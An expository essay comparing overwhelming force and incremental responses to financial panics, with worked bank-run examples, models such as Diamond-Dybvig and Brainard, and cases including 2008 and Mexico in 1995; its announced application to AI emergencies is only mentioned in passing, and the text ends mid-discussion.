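# Overwhelming force versus incremental response in financial crises, and the lessons for AI emergencies

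## How financial panics work and what authorities can do about them

A run is a rush by depositors or other short-term lenders to take their money out of a bank before others do. A financial panic is a wave of runs across many institutions at once. Banks that lose their funding this way call in loans and stop making new ones, so a panic soon reaches businesses that had no part in causing it. Governments and central banks have long intervened in banking crises. *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2021) catalogues 1,946 interventions from the Roman Empire to 2019.

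Experts still disagree about how much the authorities should commit when a panic starts, and how soon. One camp favors overwhelming force, which means committing resources credibly larger than anything the panic could require. The other favors an incremental response, which starts small and grows only when earlier steps prove insufficient. Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2008 and the US Treasury afterwards, belongs to the first camp. Even so, in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, Geithner (2019) described officials as constantly weighing two errors. If they did too much too soon, they might prop up prices that had to fall and add to moral hazard, the greater risk people take when they expect a rescue. If they moved too slowly, the run might become too strong to stop. People who plan for emergencies caused by AI systems face a similar choice between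 graded measures and a decisive halt.

### Why banks are open to runs

A bank borrows money that its depositors can withdraw at any time and lends it to people who will repay it over years. This can leave the bank illiquid, meaning short of cash now, even though its assets may be worth more than its debts. An insolvent bank owes more than its assets are worth, and waiting for its loans to be repaid would not close the gap.

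Runs can also hit companies that aren't banks. Any company that funds assets that are slow to sell with very short loans depends on its lenders renewing those loans, and a lender who expects the others to refuse has good reason to refuse first. By 2007, according to Geithner, banks made up slightly less than half of the American financial system. The rest included investment banks, money market funds and large finance companies, which had no deposit insurance and no routine access to central bank loans. Many of them relied on repo, which is short-term borrowing against securities. Brookings' *Charting the Financial Crisis* shows that repo funding tripled in the decade before 2008.

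### A bank with 100 depositors

Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors 1 each. Its loans will pay 110 if the bank holds them until they fall due, but would fetch only 80 if it sold them today. The bank is solvent, because its loans will pay 10 more than it owes, but illiquid, because it could not repay all its depositors today.

If all 100 depositors ask for their money today, the bank sells everything, pays the first 80 in line and has nothing for the last 20. A depositor who expects the others to run should therefore run too, even if she knows the loans are sound. Running gives her a four in five chance of getting her money, while she gets nothing if she stays at home.

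To pay out 1 today, the bank gives up loans that would have brought in 1.375 later (110 divided by 80), so each early withdrawal reduces its cushion of 10 by 0.375. After 26 withdrawals it can still repay everyone who waits, but after 27 it cannot, so its survival depends on what each depositor believes the other 99 will do.

Suppose the government now pledges to cover any shortfall up to 20. In the worst case, the bank raises 80 by selling its loans, the government adds 20, and all 100 depositors get their money. No depositor can lose by waiting, so nobody has a reason to queue. The bank therefore keeps its loans, and the government pays nothing. The pledge works only if depositors believe that the money exists and that the government will hand it over.

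A pledge of 10 is a gamble. It raises the number of withdrawals the bank can survive from 26 to 53, which may be enough if the alarm is mild. But a depositor who expects everyone else to run still has reason to withdraw, because 80 plus 10 pays only 90 people. If the run goes ahead, the government loses its 10 and the bank fails anyway.

The amount needed to stop a run can also grow. The price of 80 assumes that other banks are not selling the same kind of loan. Brookings describes what happens when they are: frightened lenders pull out, institutions dump assets, prices fall, and more institutions look weak. If the price of the bank's loans drops to 60, stopping the run takes a pledge of 40, and the 20 that would have been enough a week earlier is too little.

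Suppose instead that the loans are worth only 70, even to an owner who holds them to the end. This bank is 30 short before anyone panics, so lending can't solve the problem. It needs 30 that it never has to repay. A central bank could safely have lent the first bank the whole 100, because loans paying 110 would have repaid it. If it lends the second bank 35 and takes half of its loans as security, 35 depositors can leave with their money. The other 65 then have a claim on 35 of assets, or about 54 cents each, where an equal division at the start would have given everyone 70 cents. The loan has only moved the loss onto the slower depositors. Geithner gives much the same reason for not lending more to two failing investment banks in 2008. He says a loan made during the run would have financed the exit of their existing creditors.

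### The model behind the example

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) provides the underlying model. In it, 1 unit invested today returns R, which is more than 1, after two periods, but only 1 if the investment is ended after one. Depositors learn only after the first period whether they need their money then or can wait. The bank offers a form of insurance against needing it early by paying r, somewhat more than 1, to anyone who withdraws after one period. Those who wait share what is left. If a fraction f of depositors withdraw early, each of the others receives R(1 − rf)/(1 − f). Depositors who can wait are better off waiting as long as this amount is larger than r.

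*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example. Each of 100 depositors puts in 1. The bank's investment returns R = 2 per unit if held to the end, and the bank pays r = 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need their money early withdraw, the other 75 get about 1.81 each, more than they would have got by withdrawing. But if they expect more than 56.25 percent of depositors to withdraw, they do better by withdrawing too. Both the calm outcome and the run are equilibria, meaning that no depositor gains by acting differently if the others don't change what they do. A bad earnings report or a false rumor could tip the bank from one to the other if everyone expects everyone else to act on it. The bank could rule out runs by setting r at 1, but then its customers would be no better off than if they had held the investment themselves.

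Two remedies work in the model. The bank can announce that it will stop paying once withdrawals reach their normal level, which removes the reason to rush. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need cash; otherwise it turns away some who do. Alternatively, the government can insure the deposits. A private insurer would need reserves to make that promise believable, but a government can rely on its power to tax. If depositors believe the promise, they don't run, and the government doesn't have to pay. This result is the theoretical basis for the claim that a large enough commitment can be nearly free.

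Diamond and Dybvig's model assumes that investments carry no risk, a condition that people who use the claim sometimes omit. When assets are risky, a lender of last resort (a central bank that lends to institutions that cannot borrow elsewhere in a panic) faces a dilemma. If it must rescue every bank that runs short, banks will take more risk, and will do so together. If it can choose whether to lend, depositors may run because they doubt that it will.

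Historical evidence suggests that self-fulfilling runs are less common than the model's fame would imply. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) followed most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that failures with runs, which were common before deposit insurance, were strongly associated with rising losses and falling capital. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of the evidence by the same economists, concludes that most failed banks that suffered runs were probably insolvent, because their creditors recovered so little. Low recoveries are imperfect evidence of insolvency, since forced sales also reduce them.

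Correia, Luck and Verner report in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) that strong banks usually survived runs, partly by suspending withdrawals and partly with help from other banks. Their survival therefore does little to show that a run on a sound bank is harmless when no help comes. Theory also supports a middle position. In *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort*, Rochet and Vives (2004) built a model with a single equilibrium in which a solvent bank sometimes cannot raise the cash it needs in the market, even without rumors or other events unrelated to its finances.

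A huge pledge costs little if most banks in a panic resemble the one with loans worth 110, but somebody will have to pay if most resemble the one with loans worth 70. Officials often cannot tell during a panic which case they face, because solvency depends on asset values that the panic itself has pushed down.

### Bagehot's rule

The best-known advice for central banks comes from Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873). The Bank of England held the country's only large store of spare cash, and it tended to hoard that cash in a panic. Bagehot argued that it should lend instead, and gave two rules. The Bank should charge a very high rate of interest from early in the panic, so that people who were merely nervous would not borrow. At that rate, it should lend on all good banking security, "as largely as the public ask". Later writers shortened this to lending freely, on good security, at a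 high rate.

Bagehot argued that if the Bank turns away one merchant with good security, the whole market hears of it within half an hour and everyone's fear grows. He thought refusing bad security does no such harm, because unsound firms are few and would rather not draw attention to themselves. The Bank should judge security by its value in ordinary times, since the panic itself has made it hard to sell.

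Bagehot did not promise that this would always work. In the panic of 1866 the Bank of England started with about £5.8 million in reserve, lent £13 million within days, and needed the government's help. But holding back would have been worse, because the other banks would have withdrawn their deposits from it to save themselves.

Both advocates of overwhelming force and their critics can cite Bagehot's rule, which sets no limit on how much the central bank lends but sets strict terms on interest rates and collateral. Geithner notes that the rule leaves open how broadly the central bank should lend, how much risk it should take and how much damage it should try to prevent. He also points out that Bagehot never explicitly limited loans to solvent borrowers. Bagehot could assume that bad business was a tiny share of the whole, but that assumption is little help when the doubtful assets are home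 mortgages and half the financial system holds some.

### What the authorities can do

The main tools fall into a rough order, by how much risk the state takes on.

- **Loans.** The central bank lends cash and takes assets as security, usually worth more than the loan. It loses money only if the borrower fails and the security also falls short.
- **Guarantees.** The state promises to pay a bank's creditors if the bank cannot. It spends nothing at first, but it has no security to fall back on if the promise comes due. A guarantee may cover one type of debt, or, as a blanket guarantee, all or nearly all the debts of a country's banks. Any standing promise of this kind, whether of money or of guarantees, is a backstop.
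- **Asset purchases.** The state buys the doubtful loans and with them the risk that they go bad. The difficulty is the price. If it pays our bank the market's 80, the bank is still 20 short. If it pays 100, the bank can repay everyone, but the state loses 30 should the loans turn out to be worth 70.
- **Capital injections.** The state puts money into a bank as shares, which absorb losses as a loan does not. It may share in a recovery, but it stands behind every creditor if the bank fails. Metrick and Schmelzing find that governments use this tool far more than they once did, though it is complicated to arrange and politically hard.
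- **Closure.** The authorities take over the failed bank, pay the depositors they have promised to protect, and sell or wind down the rest. They become responsible for the whole balance sheet, and they may frighten creditors of similar banks.

This order is only rough, because guaranteeing a banking system full of bad loans can cost more than buying shares in a few fairly healthy banks. For the bank with loans worth 70, paying all depositors in full costs somebody 30, whichever tool the authorities use. Closing the bank is the easiest way to make its creditors bear part of that loss.

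### The crisis of 2007 to 2012

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three of its funds, and on September 14 the Bank of England gave emergency credit to Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender. The American investment bank Bear Stearns needed rescue on March 14, 2008. Its larger rival Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15. Four days later, according to Brookings, the US Treasury announced a guarantee for money market funds. In October Congress passed emergency legislation, and from the middle of that month the government guaranteed new bank debt and put capital into the biggest banks. On May 7, 2009, regulators published stress tests estimating how those banks would fare in a deeper slump. The turning point in the euro area came in July 2012, when Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, pledged to do "whatever it takes" to save the currency.

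## The case for overwhelming force

Bagehot told the Bank of England to lend as much as the public asked for. Timothy Geithner goes further, arguing that the authorities should have more money ready than the public could ask for and should let everyone see it. His memoir, *Stress Test* (2014), calls for the "use of overwhelming force to quell panics". *Stress for Success* (Gorton, 2015), a long review of the memoir by a Yale economist, largely agrees with Geithner and adds that officials need discretion over how to use the money. Gorton discloses that he consulted for a unit of AIG, the insurer that the government rescued in 2008.

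Geithner later wrote *Firefighting* (Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson, 2019) with Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, and Henry Paulson, who ran the Treasury until January 2009. They begin by conceding that most financial trouble ends on its own and that it is usually healthy to let failing firms fail. Once a crisis clearly threatens the whole system, however, they argue that "underreacting is much more dangerous than overreacting" and that half measures make the crisis worse. In their view, officials should then do everything they can to end the panic, even if it contradicts what they previously promised or believed.

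The doctrine of overwhelming force applies only to rare events. In *Are We Safe Yet?*, Geithner (2016) excludes the failure of a single large bank, a stock market crash on its own and the losses of a mild recession. He argues that panics need fundamentally different policies.

### The military analogy

Geithner called the piecemeal alternative the "Vietnam approach". Gorton links the phrase to Colin Powell, the American general who concluded after Vietnam that a country using military force should use overwhelming force. The analogy captures the danger of escalating in small steps that an opponent can match. It fits less well on cost, because military force costs money and kills people whether or not the enemy gives in, while a guarantee that creditors believe may cost nothing.

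Geithner did not use "force" to mean harshness towards banks. Equitable Growth's *From Tim Geithner* (2014) reprints his account of a White House argument in March 2009. Larry Summers, President Obama's chief economic adviser, wanted a commitment to immediately restructure any bank that ended up mostly government-owned. According to Geithner, Summers often implied that Geithner favored tentative half-measures. Geithner replied that nationalizing banks before they had clearly failed could spread panic and would leave taxpayers with the banks' losses. The Summers plan might also have needed another $200 billion to $400 billion, more than the government had left. One of Geithner's aides cited another Powell maxim, "if you break it, you own it", as an argument against the plan.

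Geithner and Summers both thought they were proposing decisive action. Geithner measured force by how much protection creditors could count on. Equitable Growth thought Summers was right and that Geithner's approach risked a Japanese-style lost decade.

### Mexico, 1995

Gorton traces the doctrine to what Geithner saw in Mexico and Asia while working on earlier crises as a Treasury official. In *Restructuring and Forgiveness in Financial Crises A*, McNamara, Rhee and Metrick describe how the Mexican government tried to keep its currency steady against the dollar while investors were leaving. During 1994 it relied more and more on tesobonos, short-term notes tied to the dollar, and the amount outstanding rose from $3.1 billion in March to $29.2 billion in December.

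On December 20 the government devalued the peso by 15 percent and tried to hold the new rate. Defending it used up half the central bank's remaining reserves in two days, and on December 22 the government let the peso float. By early January Mexico had $40 billion to $50 billion of foreign debt coming due soon and almost no reserves to pay it with.

Foreign help came in steps.

| Date | Support on offer | What followed |
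|---|---|---|
| March 1994 | $6 billion American credit line | Reserves fell by nearly 30 percent by the end of April, then held until autumn |
| January 2, 1995 | $18 billion from governments, central banks and commercial banks | The peso kept falling |
| January 12, 1995 | American proposal to guarantee $40 billion of new loans | Congress would not pass it |
| January 31, 1995 | $48.8 billion package | The peso fell until Mexico tightened its budget in March |

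The $40 billion proposal was an early use of Geithner's reasoning. *The Fed's "Tequila Crisis"* (Sablik, 2017) reports that Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Summers, then the department's top international official, first suggested $25 billion. The administration raised the figure to make sure it would calm markets.

When Congress balked, President Clinton turned to the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a Treasury reserve for currency operations that he could use without a vote. It supplied $20 billion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) added $17.8 billion, its largest commitment up to then. Canada offered $1 billion and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, offered $10 billion. But Mexico could draw on that $10 billion only by posting an equal amount of liquid collateral, which made it useless in practice. The package is the best-known early example of overwhelming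 force, but without that $10 billion it came to $38.8 billion, slightly less than the lowest estimate of the debts coming due.

The U.S. lent to Mexico on strict terms. Mexico paid an interest rate on its medium-term borrowing that reflected the risk of lending to it. It had to submit a financial plan, justify each request for funds and follow an IMF program meant to halve its external deficit within a year. It also pledged its oil reserves as collateral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Makes Early Payoff on U.S. Loan*.

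The announcement did not stop the run. Between early February and early March the peso fell from about 5.5 to almost 7.5 per dollar, and Summers reportedly offered to resign. On March 9 Mexico announced tax increases, higher public prices and spending cuts worth 1.5 percent of its national income. The peso rose 18 percent the next day, and by May Mexico could sell bonds abroad again. A second scare pushed the peso to a new low in the autumn, and growth returned in 1996.

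Mexico borrowed about $28 billion, including roughly $13 billion from the United States. It repaid the last $3.5 billion it owed the United States in January 1997, more than three years early. The Clinton White House (1997) estimated that the loans earned taxpayers nearly $580 million more than Treasury notes would have paid. That comparison doesn't account for the risk of default, so it shows only that the loan turned out well. Mexicans lost much more in the crisis than U.S. taxpayers gained, with a severe recession and inflation of 52 percent in 1995.

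Rubin later concluded from the experience that money is no substitute for strong policy, but that providing too little sometimes costs more than providing too much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Rubin doctrine of international finance v. Greenspan doctrine* lists this among several principles from his memoir. Mexico fits both parts of this principle. The $18 billion package failed, and the much larger one also failed until the budget measures arrived. Nobody can tell from this one case whether those measures would have worked with less money. Grenville, an Australian economist who reviewed *Stress Test*, complained that Geithner never explains what the earlier crises taught him.

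### Why a larger commitment might cost less

The argument starts from what creditors believe. People who lend to banks for a day or a week normally have no reason to study the assets behind their loans. Gorton argues that this makes such lending convenient, and that a panic begins when bad news gives lenders a reason to look. They cannot tell which banks hold the bad assets, so they pull back from all of them. Market prices are little help. Geithner gives the example of a security that sold for $100 a month ago, would not sell for even $30 today and might be worth $89 in five years.

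No bank can end a panic alone, and private lenders as a group cannot either, because they are the ones running. Geithner concludes that only the state can supply money on the scale needed. Creditors will compare the amount it offers with the amount that could still be withdrawn. Geithner recalls that in Thailand in 1997, officials wanted to put enough "money in the window" to look large relative to the debts on which creditors could run. The image comes from old bank runs, when, he says, bankers displayed gold or silver to reassure depositors.

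The larger promise can also be the cheaper one, as the bank with 100 depositors shows. Suppose officials do not know whether its loans are worth 110 or 70. An unlimited guarantee costs nothing if the loans are worth 110 and 30 if they are worth 70, while a pledge of 10 costs 10 whenever a run goes ahead. If the small pledge is certain to fail, the guarantee costs less on average as long as the chance that the loans are worth 70 is below one in three. If the small pledge would calm the depositors of a sound bank half the time, that chance must be below one in five for the guarantee to cost less.

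These calculations count only the government's money. Suppose the bank's failure would also do damage of 20 to the rest of the economy, which the guarantee would prevent. Counting that damage, the guarantee never costs more than the small pledge, whatever the odds. This is why its defenders care so much about whether a crisis is systemic. Critics would add a cost to the guarantee for the risks that other banks take after seeing it.

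Finally, after a small commitment fails, some creditors have left, the amount needed has grown, and the remaining creditors have seen an official promise fall short. In a passage Geithner quotes, Bagehot wrote that lending a great deal without convincing the public that you will lend enough is "the worst of all policies", because the central bank takes the risk and the panic continues anyway. Geithner applies this warning to his own actions in March 2008, when he and his colleagues worried that their first emergency loans to investment banks implied a protection they had no power to give.

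The effect of a small first step depends largely on how creditors interpret it. It speeds up the run if they think it is the most the authorities can do, but it may steady them if they are confident the government will pay more.

### What the doctrine requires

Advocates of overwhelming force say that governments can use it only under certain conditions, one of which is legal authority. Geithner wants officials to be able to fund any type of institution whose short-term debts are large enough to matter, guarantee debts at the core of the financial system, put capital into banks and manage the failure of big firms. He argues that a government with those powers could let more banks fail, because it could keep the damage from spreading. The United States lacked several of these powers in 2007, and Congress has since restricted some that the government used in 2008.

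The state must also be solvent. A guarantee calms doubts about banks only if people trust the government's power to tax, and Gorton notes that not every government has that trust at all times. Mexico had to rely on the credit of the United States. Rescues and recessions also weaken that trust by adding to public debt. By Geithner's figures, American public debt rose from about 35 percent of national income in 2007 to 75 percent at the end of 2009, mostly because of the recession.

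Political consent is harder to get. In *Stress Test*, Geithner writes that things had to get much worse before Congress would consider giving officials more power. Gorton would have let Lehman Brothers fail, because a rescue would have provoked a backlash against the Federal Reserve and Congress would probably not have passed the $700 billion rescue law without the collapse. If he is right, a democracy may be unable to use overwhelming force early, because voters and legislators agree to it only after seeing the damage it should have prevented.

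Clinton avoided the problem in 1995 by going around Congress, and some central bankers objected. Sablik reports that Lawrence Lindsey, a Federal Reserve governor, called the political risk enormous and doubted that everyone would forget. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, answered that people would forget if the plan worked but not if it failed.

The timing of a huge commitment also matters. According to Gorton, one that comes too early may lead investors to believe that things are worse than they had thought, while one that comes too late will not work. Bernanke and colleagues admit that officials find it hard to tell a minor disturbance from the start of a major crisis. When in doubt, Geithner favors acting sooner, provided that officials have the full set of powers and see a substantial risk of panic.

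Even when all these conditions hold, nobody can know in advance how much is enough, as Gorton says. Early in 2009 Geithner and Summers warned Obama that they might have to ask for a second fund like the $700 billion one. A promise can avoid naming a figure, as Mario Draghi's "whatever it takes" did in 2012, but creditors still have to believe it.

The doctrine of overwhelming force is hard to test, because any failure can be explained by saying that the force was too small or not credible enough. Geithner says that the 1997 rescue of South Korea looked overwhelming to the officials who designed it, and that the run continued because markets doubted the commitment. A fair test needs a measure chosen beforehand, such as the usable rescue money divided by the money creditors could withdraw. By that measure, the January 1995 package for Mexico fell short, yet Mexico recovered.

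### The reply on moral hazard

Critics objected throughout the crisis that rescues create moral hazard. *Stress Test* calls the more insistent of them "moral hazard fundamentalists". Geithner accepted that the danger was real but complained that the critics offered no workable alternative. He added that any measure strong enough to calm a panic would face the same charge. Bernanke and colleagues argue that encouraging future risk-taking does much less harm than a collapse now. They would address moral hazard after the crisis, through tighter regulation.

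Gorton also argues from history that short-term debt is the root cause of financial crises. Runs happened long before central banks, deposit insurance or government rescues existed, and the United States had no financial crisis between 1934 and 2007 although it had both deposit insurance and very large banks. This history shows that panics can happen without moral hazard, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that rescues make the next panic larger.

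The critics' main example is the 1995 rescue of Mexico. Hetzel (2010), in *International Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, argues that the rescue made banks willing to hold large amounts of short-term debt in countries allied with the United States, and that this debt made the Asian crisis possible. Sablik notes that the rescue was more than ten times the size of American help to Mexico in 1982, and that loans to Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea came to $118 billion two years after the rescue. This sequence fits Hetzel's account, but it cannot show that banks would have lent less to Asia if Mexico had defaulted.

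Leaving moral hazard to later reform also assumes that the reform will keep working. Geithner himself doubts this, writing that strict capital rules push risk towards firms outside the regulators' reach and that regulation will always be behind. The standing emergency powers he wants would make the problem worse, because the more certain creditors are of a rescue, the less reason they have to be careful. The reply is therefore more convincing about priorities during a panic than about the effects of several decades of rescues.

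### The doctrine since 2008

Geithner repeated his main points in Bloomberg's *Tim Geithner on How to Fight the Next Financial Crisis* (2025), an interview at the launch of Yale's New Bagehot Project. The project is an online collection of past interventions meant to help officials design new ones. He said that a credible commitment was essential but that stating it was not enough: "People need to see it." He also said that the United States was late to escalate in 2008 because the authority to act had to come from Congress, where things have to feel terrible before anyone acts, and because few officials had lived through a real panic.

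His example of the second problem was the Doomsday Book, a thick binder at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It recorded what the bank had done in past emergencies, but all of them since the Great Depression had been fairly mild. In 2008, officials would argue for copying Sweden's response to its own banking crisis without knowing what that response had been. Geithner now wants the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to have emergency powers before a crisis, subject to limits and disclosure rules. He concedes that the government gave households too little support after 2008, and gave it too late.

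Timothy Massad, who oversaw the rescue fund at the Treasury from 2010, applied the lesson of the financial crisis to the Covid-19 pandemic. On March 13, 2020, in *Coronavirus pandemic*, Massad (2020) urged the government to "act fast and with overwhelming force". He wanted it to support household incomes and to organize, and if necessary pay for, the production of tests and hospital equipment, as it had organized war production in the 1940s. He argued that when information is poor, doing too much is better than doing too little. He also noted that in 2008 officials had found it much quicker to put capital into banks on broad terms than to value and buy their mortgage assets. He therefore put speed and breadth ahead of precise targeting, even if some money reached people who did not need it.

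Part of the financial argument does not apply to a pandemic. A guarantee works by changing what depositors expect, but a virus spreads whatever people believe about the government's resources. The tests, hospital beds and household payments that Massad wanted all had to be paid for in full. The case for speed still applies, because an epidemic, like a run, becomes harder to stop as it grows. The claim that a bigger commitment may cost less then depends on the damage it prevents, rather than on the hope that nobody will draw the money. Geithner, who praised the pandemic response for its speed and force, told Bloomberg that there were good arguments that the United States had overdone it.

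## The case for measured steps

Supporters of an incremental response accept that some panics need a great deal of public money, but they doubt that officials can recognize those panics early. They also think the doctrine of overwhelming force leaves out several drawbacks. Officials don't know how large an effect their measures will have. Rescues encourage risk-taking, and a huge one can itself frighten people. Money and legal powers run out. Officials who act in stages can learn from each stage, which they can't do if they commit everything on the first day.

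### Brainard's argument for a smaller dose

In 1967 the American economist William Brainard worked out how strongly a policymaker should act when unsure how well a policy works. Suppose that a dose u of some measure has an effect of θu, where θ is uncertain and has mean m and variance s². The policymaker wants an effect of T and tries to minimize the expected squared error, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. The expected squared error is

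(mu − T)² + s²u²

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the variance that the policy itself creates, which grows with the dose. The sum is smallest where its derivative, 2m(mu − T) + 2s²u, equals zero. That gives a best dose of

u = mT/(m² + s²)

If the average effect of each unit of policy (m) is 1, its standard deviation (s) is 0.5 and the target (T) is 100, the best dose is 80. A policymaker who ignored the uncertainty would choose 100, which hits the target on average but can miss it widely. A dose of 80 falls 20 short on average, but it lowers the expected squared error from 2,500 to 2,000. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Powell (2018) compared this to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength you don't know. A cautious first step leaves part of the problem in place, so the policymaker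 has to keep acting. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* calls this pattern gradualism.

Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, study policymakers who have only rough estimates of what their policies do. Treating those estimates as exact can be disastrous, because a small estimated effect then implies an enormous intervention. If the policymaker has several targets, the rule with the best worst case is to do nothing, regardless of the data. Montiel Olea and colleagues still recommend a scaled-down intervention, because doing nothing wastes the information in the estimates.

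The reduction may be small in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a survey of research on monetary policy, cites one estimate that uncertainty should weaken the central bank's response by only 2.5 percent. It also describes a model in which uncertainty about how long inflation will last calls for a stronger response. But central banks have decades of data on interest rates and very little on emergency guarantees, so the reduction could be much larger in a panic.

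### When falling short means failing

Brainard's result depends on measuring failure by squared error, under which overshooting a target of 100 by 20 is as bad as falling short by 20. In a bank run, the extra 20 may sit unused, while a shortfall of 20 may cause the bank to fail.

Suppose instead that a run stops only if θu reaches 100, and that θ is normally distributed with the same mean and variance as before. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure θ for a real panic.

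| Dose | Expected squared error | Chance that the run stops |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,000 | 31% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 84% |

By Brainard's measure, a dose of 200 is ten times as bad as a dose of 80, but it is easily the best of the three doses for an official who only wants to stop the run.

Even then, there is a limit to how much force makes sense. Suppose each unit of the dose costs 1, whether or not the rescue works. Going from 100 to 200 units raises the chance of success by 34 percentage points, which is worth the money if a failed rescue would do more than about 290 in damage. Going from 200 to 400 adds only 9 points, which is worth the money only if the damage would exceed about 2,200. A guarantee that nobody draws on costs much less, which is why the doctrine of overwhelming force relies so heavily on guarantees.

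Powell made an exception for financial crises in the same speech. He thought a promise to do whatever it takes would work better than "We will take cautious steps toward doing whatever it takes." Mario Draghi, who made the original promise in 2012, also endorsed Brainard's principle. The Banque de France quotes him as saying "in a dark room you move with tiny steps".

The Banque de France also describes a problem that Dupraz and colleagues identified in 2023, which arises when people can foresee the central bank's caution. If firms know the central bank will respond only partly to inflation, they expect more inflation and raise their prices. In the simplest version of the model, the central bank ends up doing as much as it would have without the caution, but inflation is higher. Depositors who expect a timid rescue have a similar reason to withdraw their money. In a version of the model where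 people need time to learn how serious the shock is, the central bank has room to be cautious at first.

The dispute over how large a response should be therefore depends partly on whether the harm is gradual or has a threshold. A single bank facing a run either survives or doesn't. In a system of banks with different strengths, if one bank's failure doesn't affect the others, each extra bit of help saves a few more banks, which makes the harm look gradual. If one failure starts runs on the rest, the whole system may have a threshold. Geithner writes that officials cannot clearly see the point at which a necessary fall in prices and a few failures turn into a panic. This is a problem for both sides, because officials who can't see the threshold don't know whether a measured step will reach it or whether they need to reach it at all.

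### How a limited loan can stop a run

The IMF can rarely cover everything that lenders could withdraw, so it relies on catalytic finance, a limited loan that persuades private lenders to stay. Some economists think that a rescue must cover everything or not happen at all, but *International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* (Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini, 2003) presents a model of how a limited loan can work.

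In the model, a country owes short-term debts of D, holds liquid reserves of M and has invested I in projects that pay R per unit if nobody disturbs them. Ending a project early brings in only R/(1 + κ), so a higher κ means a more wasteful sale. If a fraction x of lenders withdraw and the IMF lends L, the country can pay its debts as long as R is at least

(D − M)/I + κ(xD − M − L)/I

The second term counts only when withdrawals are larger than M + L, because until then the country doesn't have to sell anything.

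Suppose that D and I are both 100, M is 20, κ is 0.5 and R is 0.9. The country is solvent, because without a run it would need a return of only 0.8. With no loan, it fails if more than 40 percent of its lenders leave, and a loan of 30 raises that threshold to 70 percent. The country would need a loan of 60 to survive if every lender left.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the loan of 30 might achieve nothing, because lenders who all expect each other to run would still be right to run. Corsetti and colleagues assume instead that each lender has slightly different information about the country, as do Morris and Shin (2006) in *Catalytic finance*. No lender can be certain what the others will do, and the result is a single equilibrium in which lenders stay if their own information is favorable enough.

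The loan can prevent a run even if it is too small to cover every withdrawal. Suppose, for simplicity, that a lender on the borderline between staying and leaving thinks every possible number of withdrawals is equally likely, and will stay only if the country has at least a 60 percent chance of surviving. If R is 0.9, that chance is 40 percent without the loan, so she leaves, and 70 percent with it, so she stays. Others with similar information do the same, so the loan prevents the run.

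Corsetti and colleagues trace the all-or-nothing view to models in which a country suffers the same penalty whether it falls "one cent or one billion dollars short". In their model, a small shortfall forces the country to sell only a few projects. In *Bank Failures*, Correia and colleagues derive a related result for banks. The more cash a bank can raise from other banks, the narrower the range of conditions in which a run can cause it to fail while it is solvent.

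In the model, more lenders stay when the loan is larger, so the theory gives no reason to prefer a small loan for its own sake. No loan works if the country's finances turn out to be very weak. Mexico's 1995 rescue, which combined a partial loan with a tighter budget, fits this account fairly well.

Evidence on the size of IMF loans is mixed. In *Doing More With Less*, Krahnke (2020) studied up to 103 countries between 1990 and 2018 and found that IMF programs generally attracted private money, but that the effect weakened, and possibly reversed, above a certain size. He suggests several reasons. The IMF expects repayment before other creditors, so a big loan leaves less for everyone else if the country defaults. The IMF may also be less willing to enforce its conditions after lending a great deal, and private lenders can use its money to get out. However, Krahnke cites Chapman and colleagues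 (2017), who associate larger crisis loans with lower government borrowing costs, though he doubts their method.

### Moral hazard and bargaining power

Henry Thornton, an English writer on central banking, warned in 1802 that if the Bank of England rescued country banks every time their own rashness got them into trouble, it might "encourage their improvidence". Some modern critics would keep rescues rare and small even if small ones failed to stop runs. Corsetti and colleagues associate this position with the Meltzer Commission, which reviewed the IMF for the U.S. Congress.

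A promise of unlimited support also weakens the government's position when it asks private creditors to share the cost. Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz (2022) model a rescue as a negotiation between a regulator and the creditors of troubled banks. The creditors contribute only if they believe the regulator would otherwise let insolvent banks fail, and an official who has already promised to do whatever it takes can't credibly make that threat.

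Private rescues sometimes happen. In 1998 the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded a group of financial firms to prevent the disorderly collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund. Geithner notes that private rescues work when strong firms can absorb the weak one, and probably won't when a whole class of firms is in trouble. The threat to let banks fail is therefore least believable in the panics where he wants overwhelming force.

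Supporters of rescues argue that moral hazard can wait until the panic is over, and also that rescues can encourage reform. A government may avoid painful reforms if it expects a run to ruin them anyway. Corsetti and colleagues show that the prospect of emergency loans can then make reform more attractive. In an earlier version of their paper, Morris and Shin found that bailouts sometimes create moral hazard and sometimes encourage governments to prevent crises.

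*Bailouts and systemic insurance* (2014) applies similar reasoning to banks. A careful bank can still fail because other banks do, so protecting it from their failures gives it more reason to be careful. The effect is strongest when failures spread easily and rescued banks gain little from the rescue. These models don't measure how large either effect is, but they suggest that a government worried about moral hazard should look at the terms of a rescue as well as its size.

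### Rescues that cause alarm

Investors read an intervention as a sign of what officials fear. On March 11, 2008, the Federal Reserve offered to lend Treasury bonds to major securities dealers in exchange for mortgage-related securities that were becoming hard to sell. According to Geithner, investors' reactions were mixed. Some took the offer as a plan to help Bear Stearns, and some feared that the Federal Reserve knew of serious trouble at the big investment banks. Bear Stearns needed a rescue three days later.

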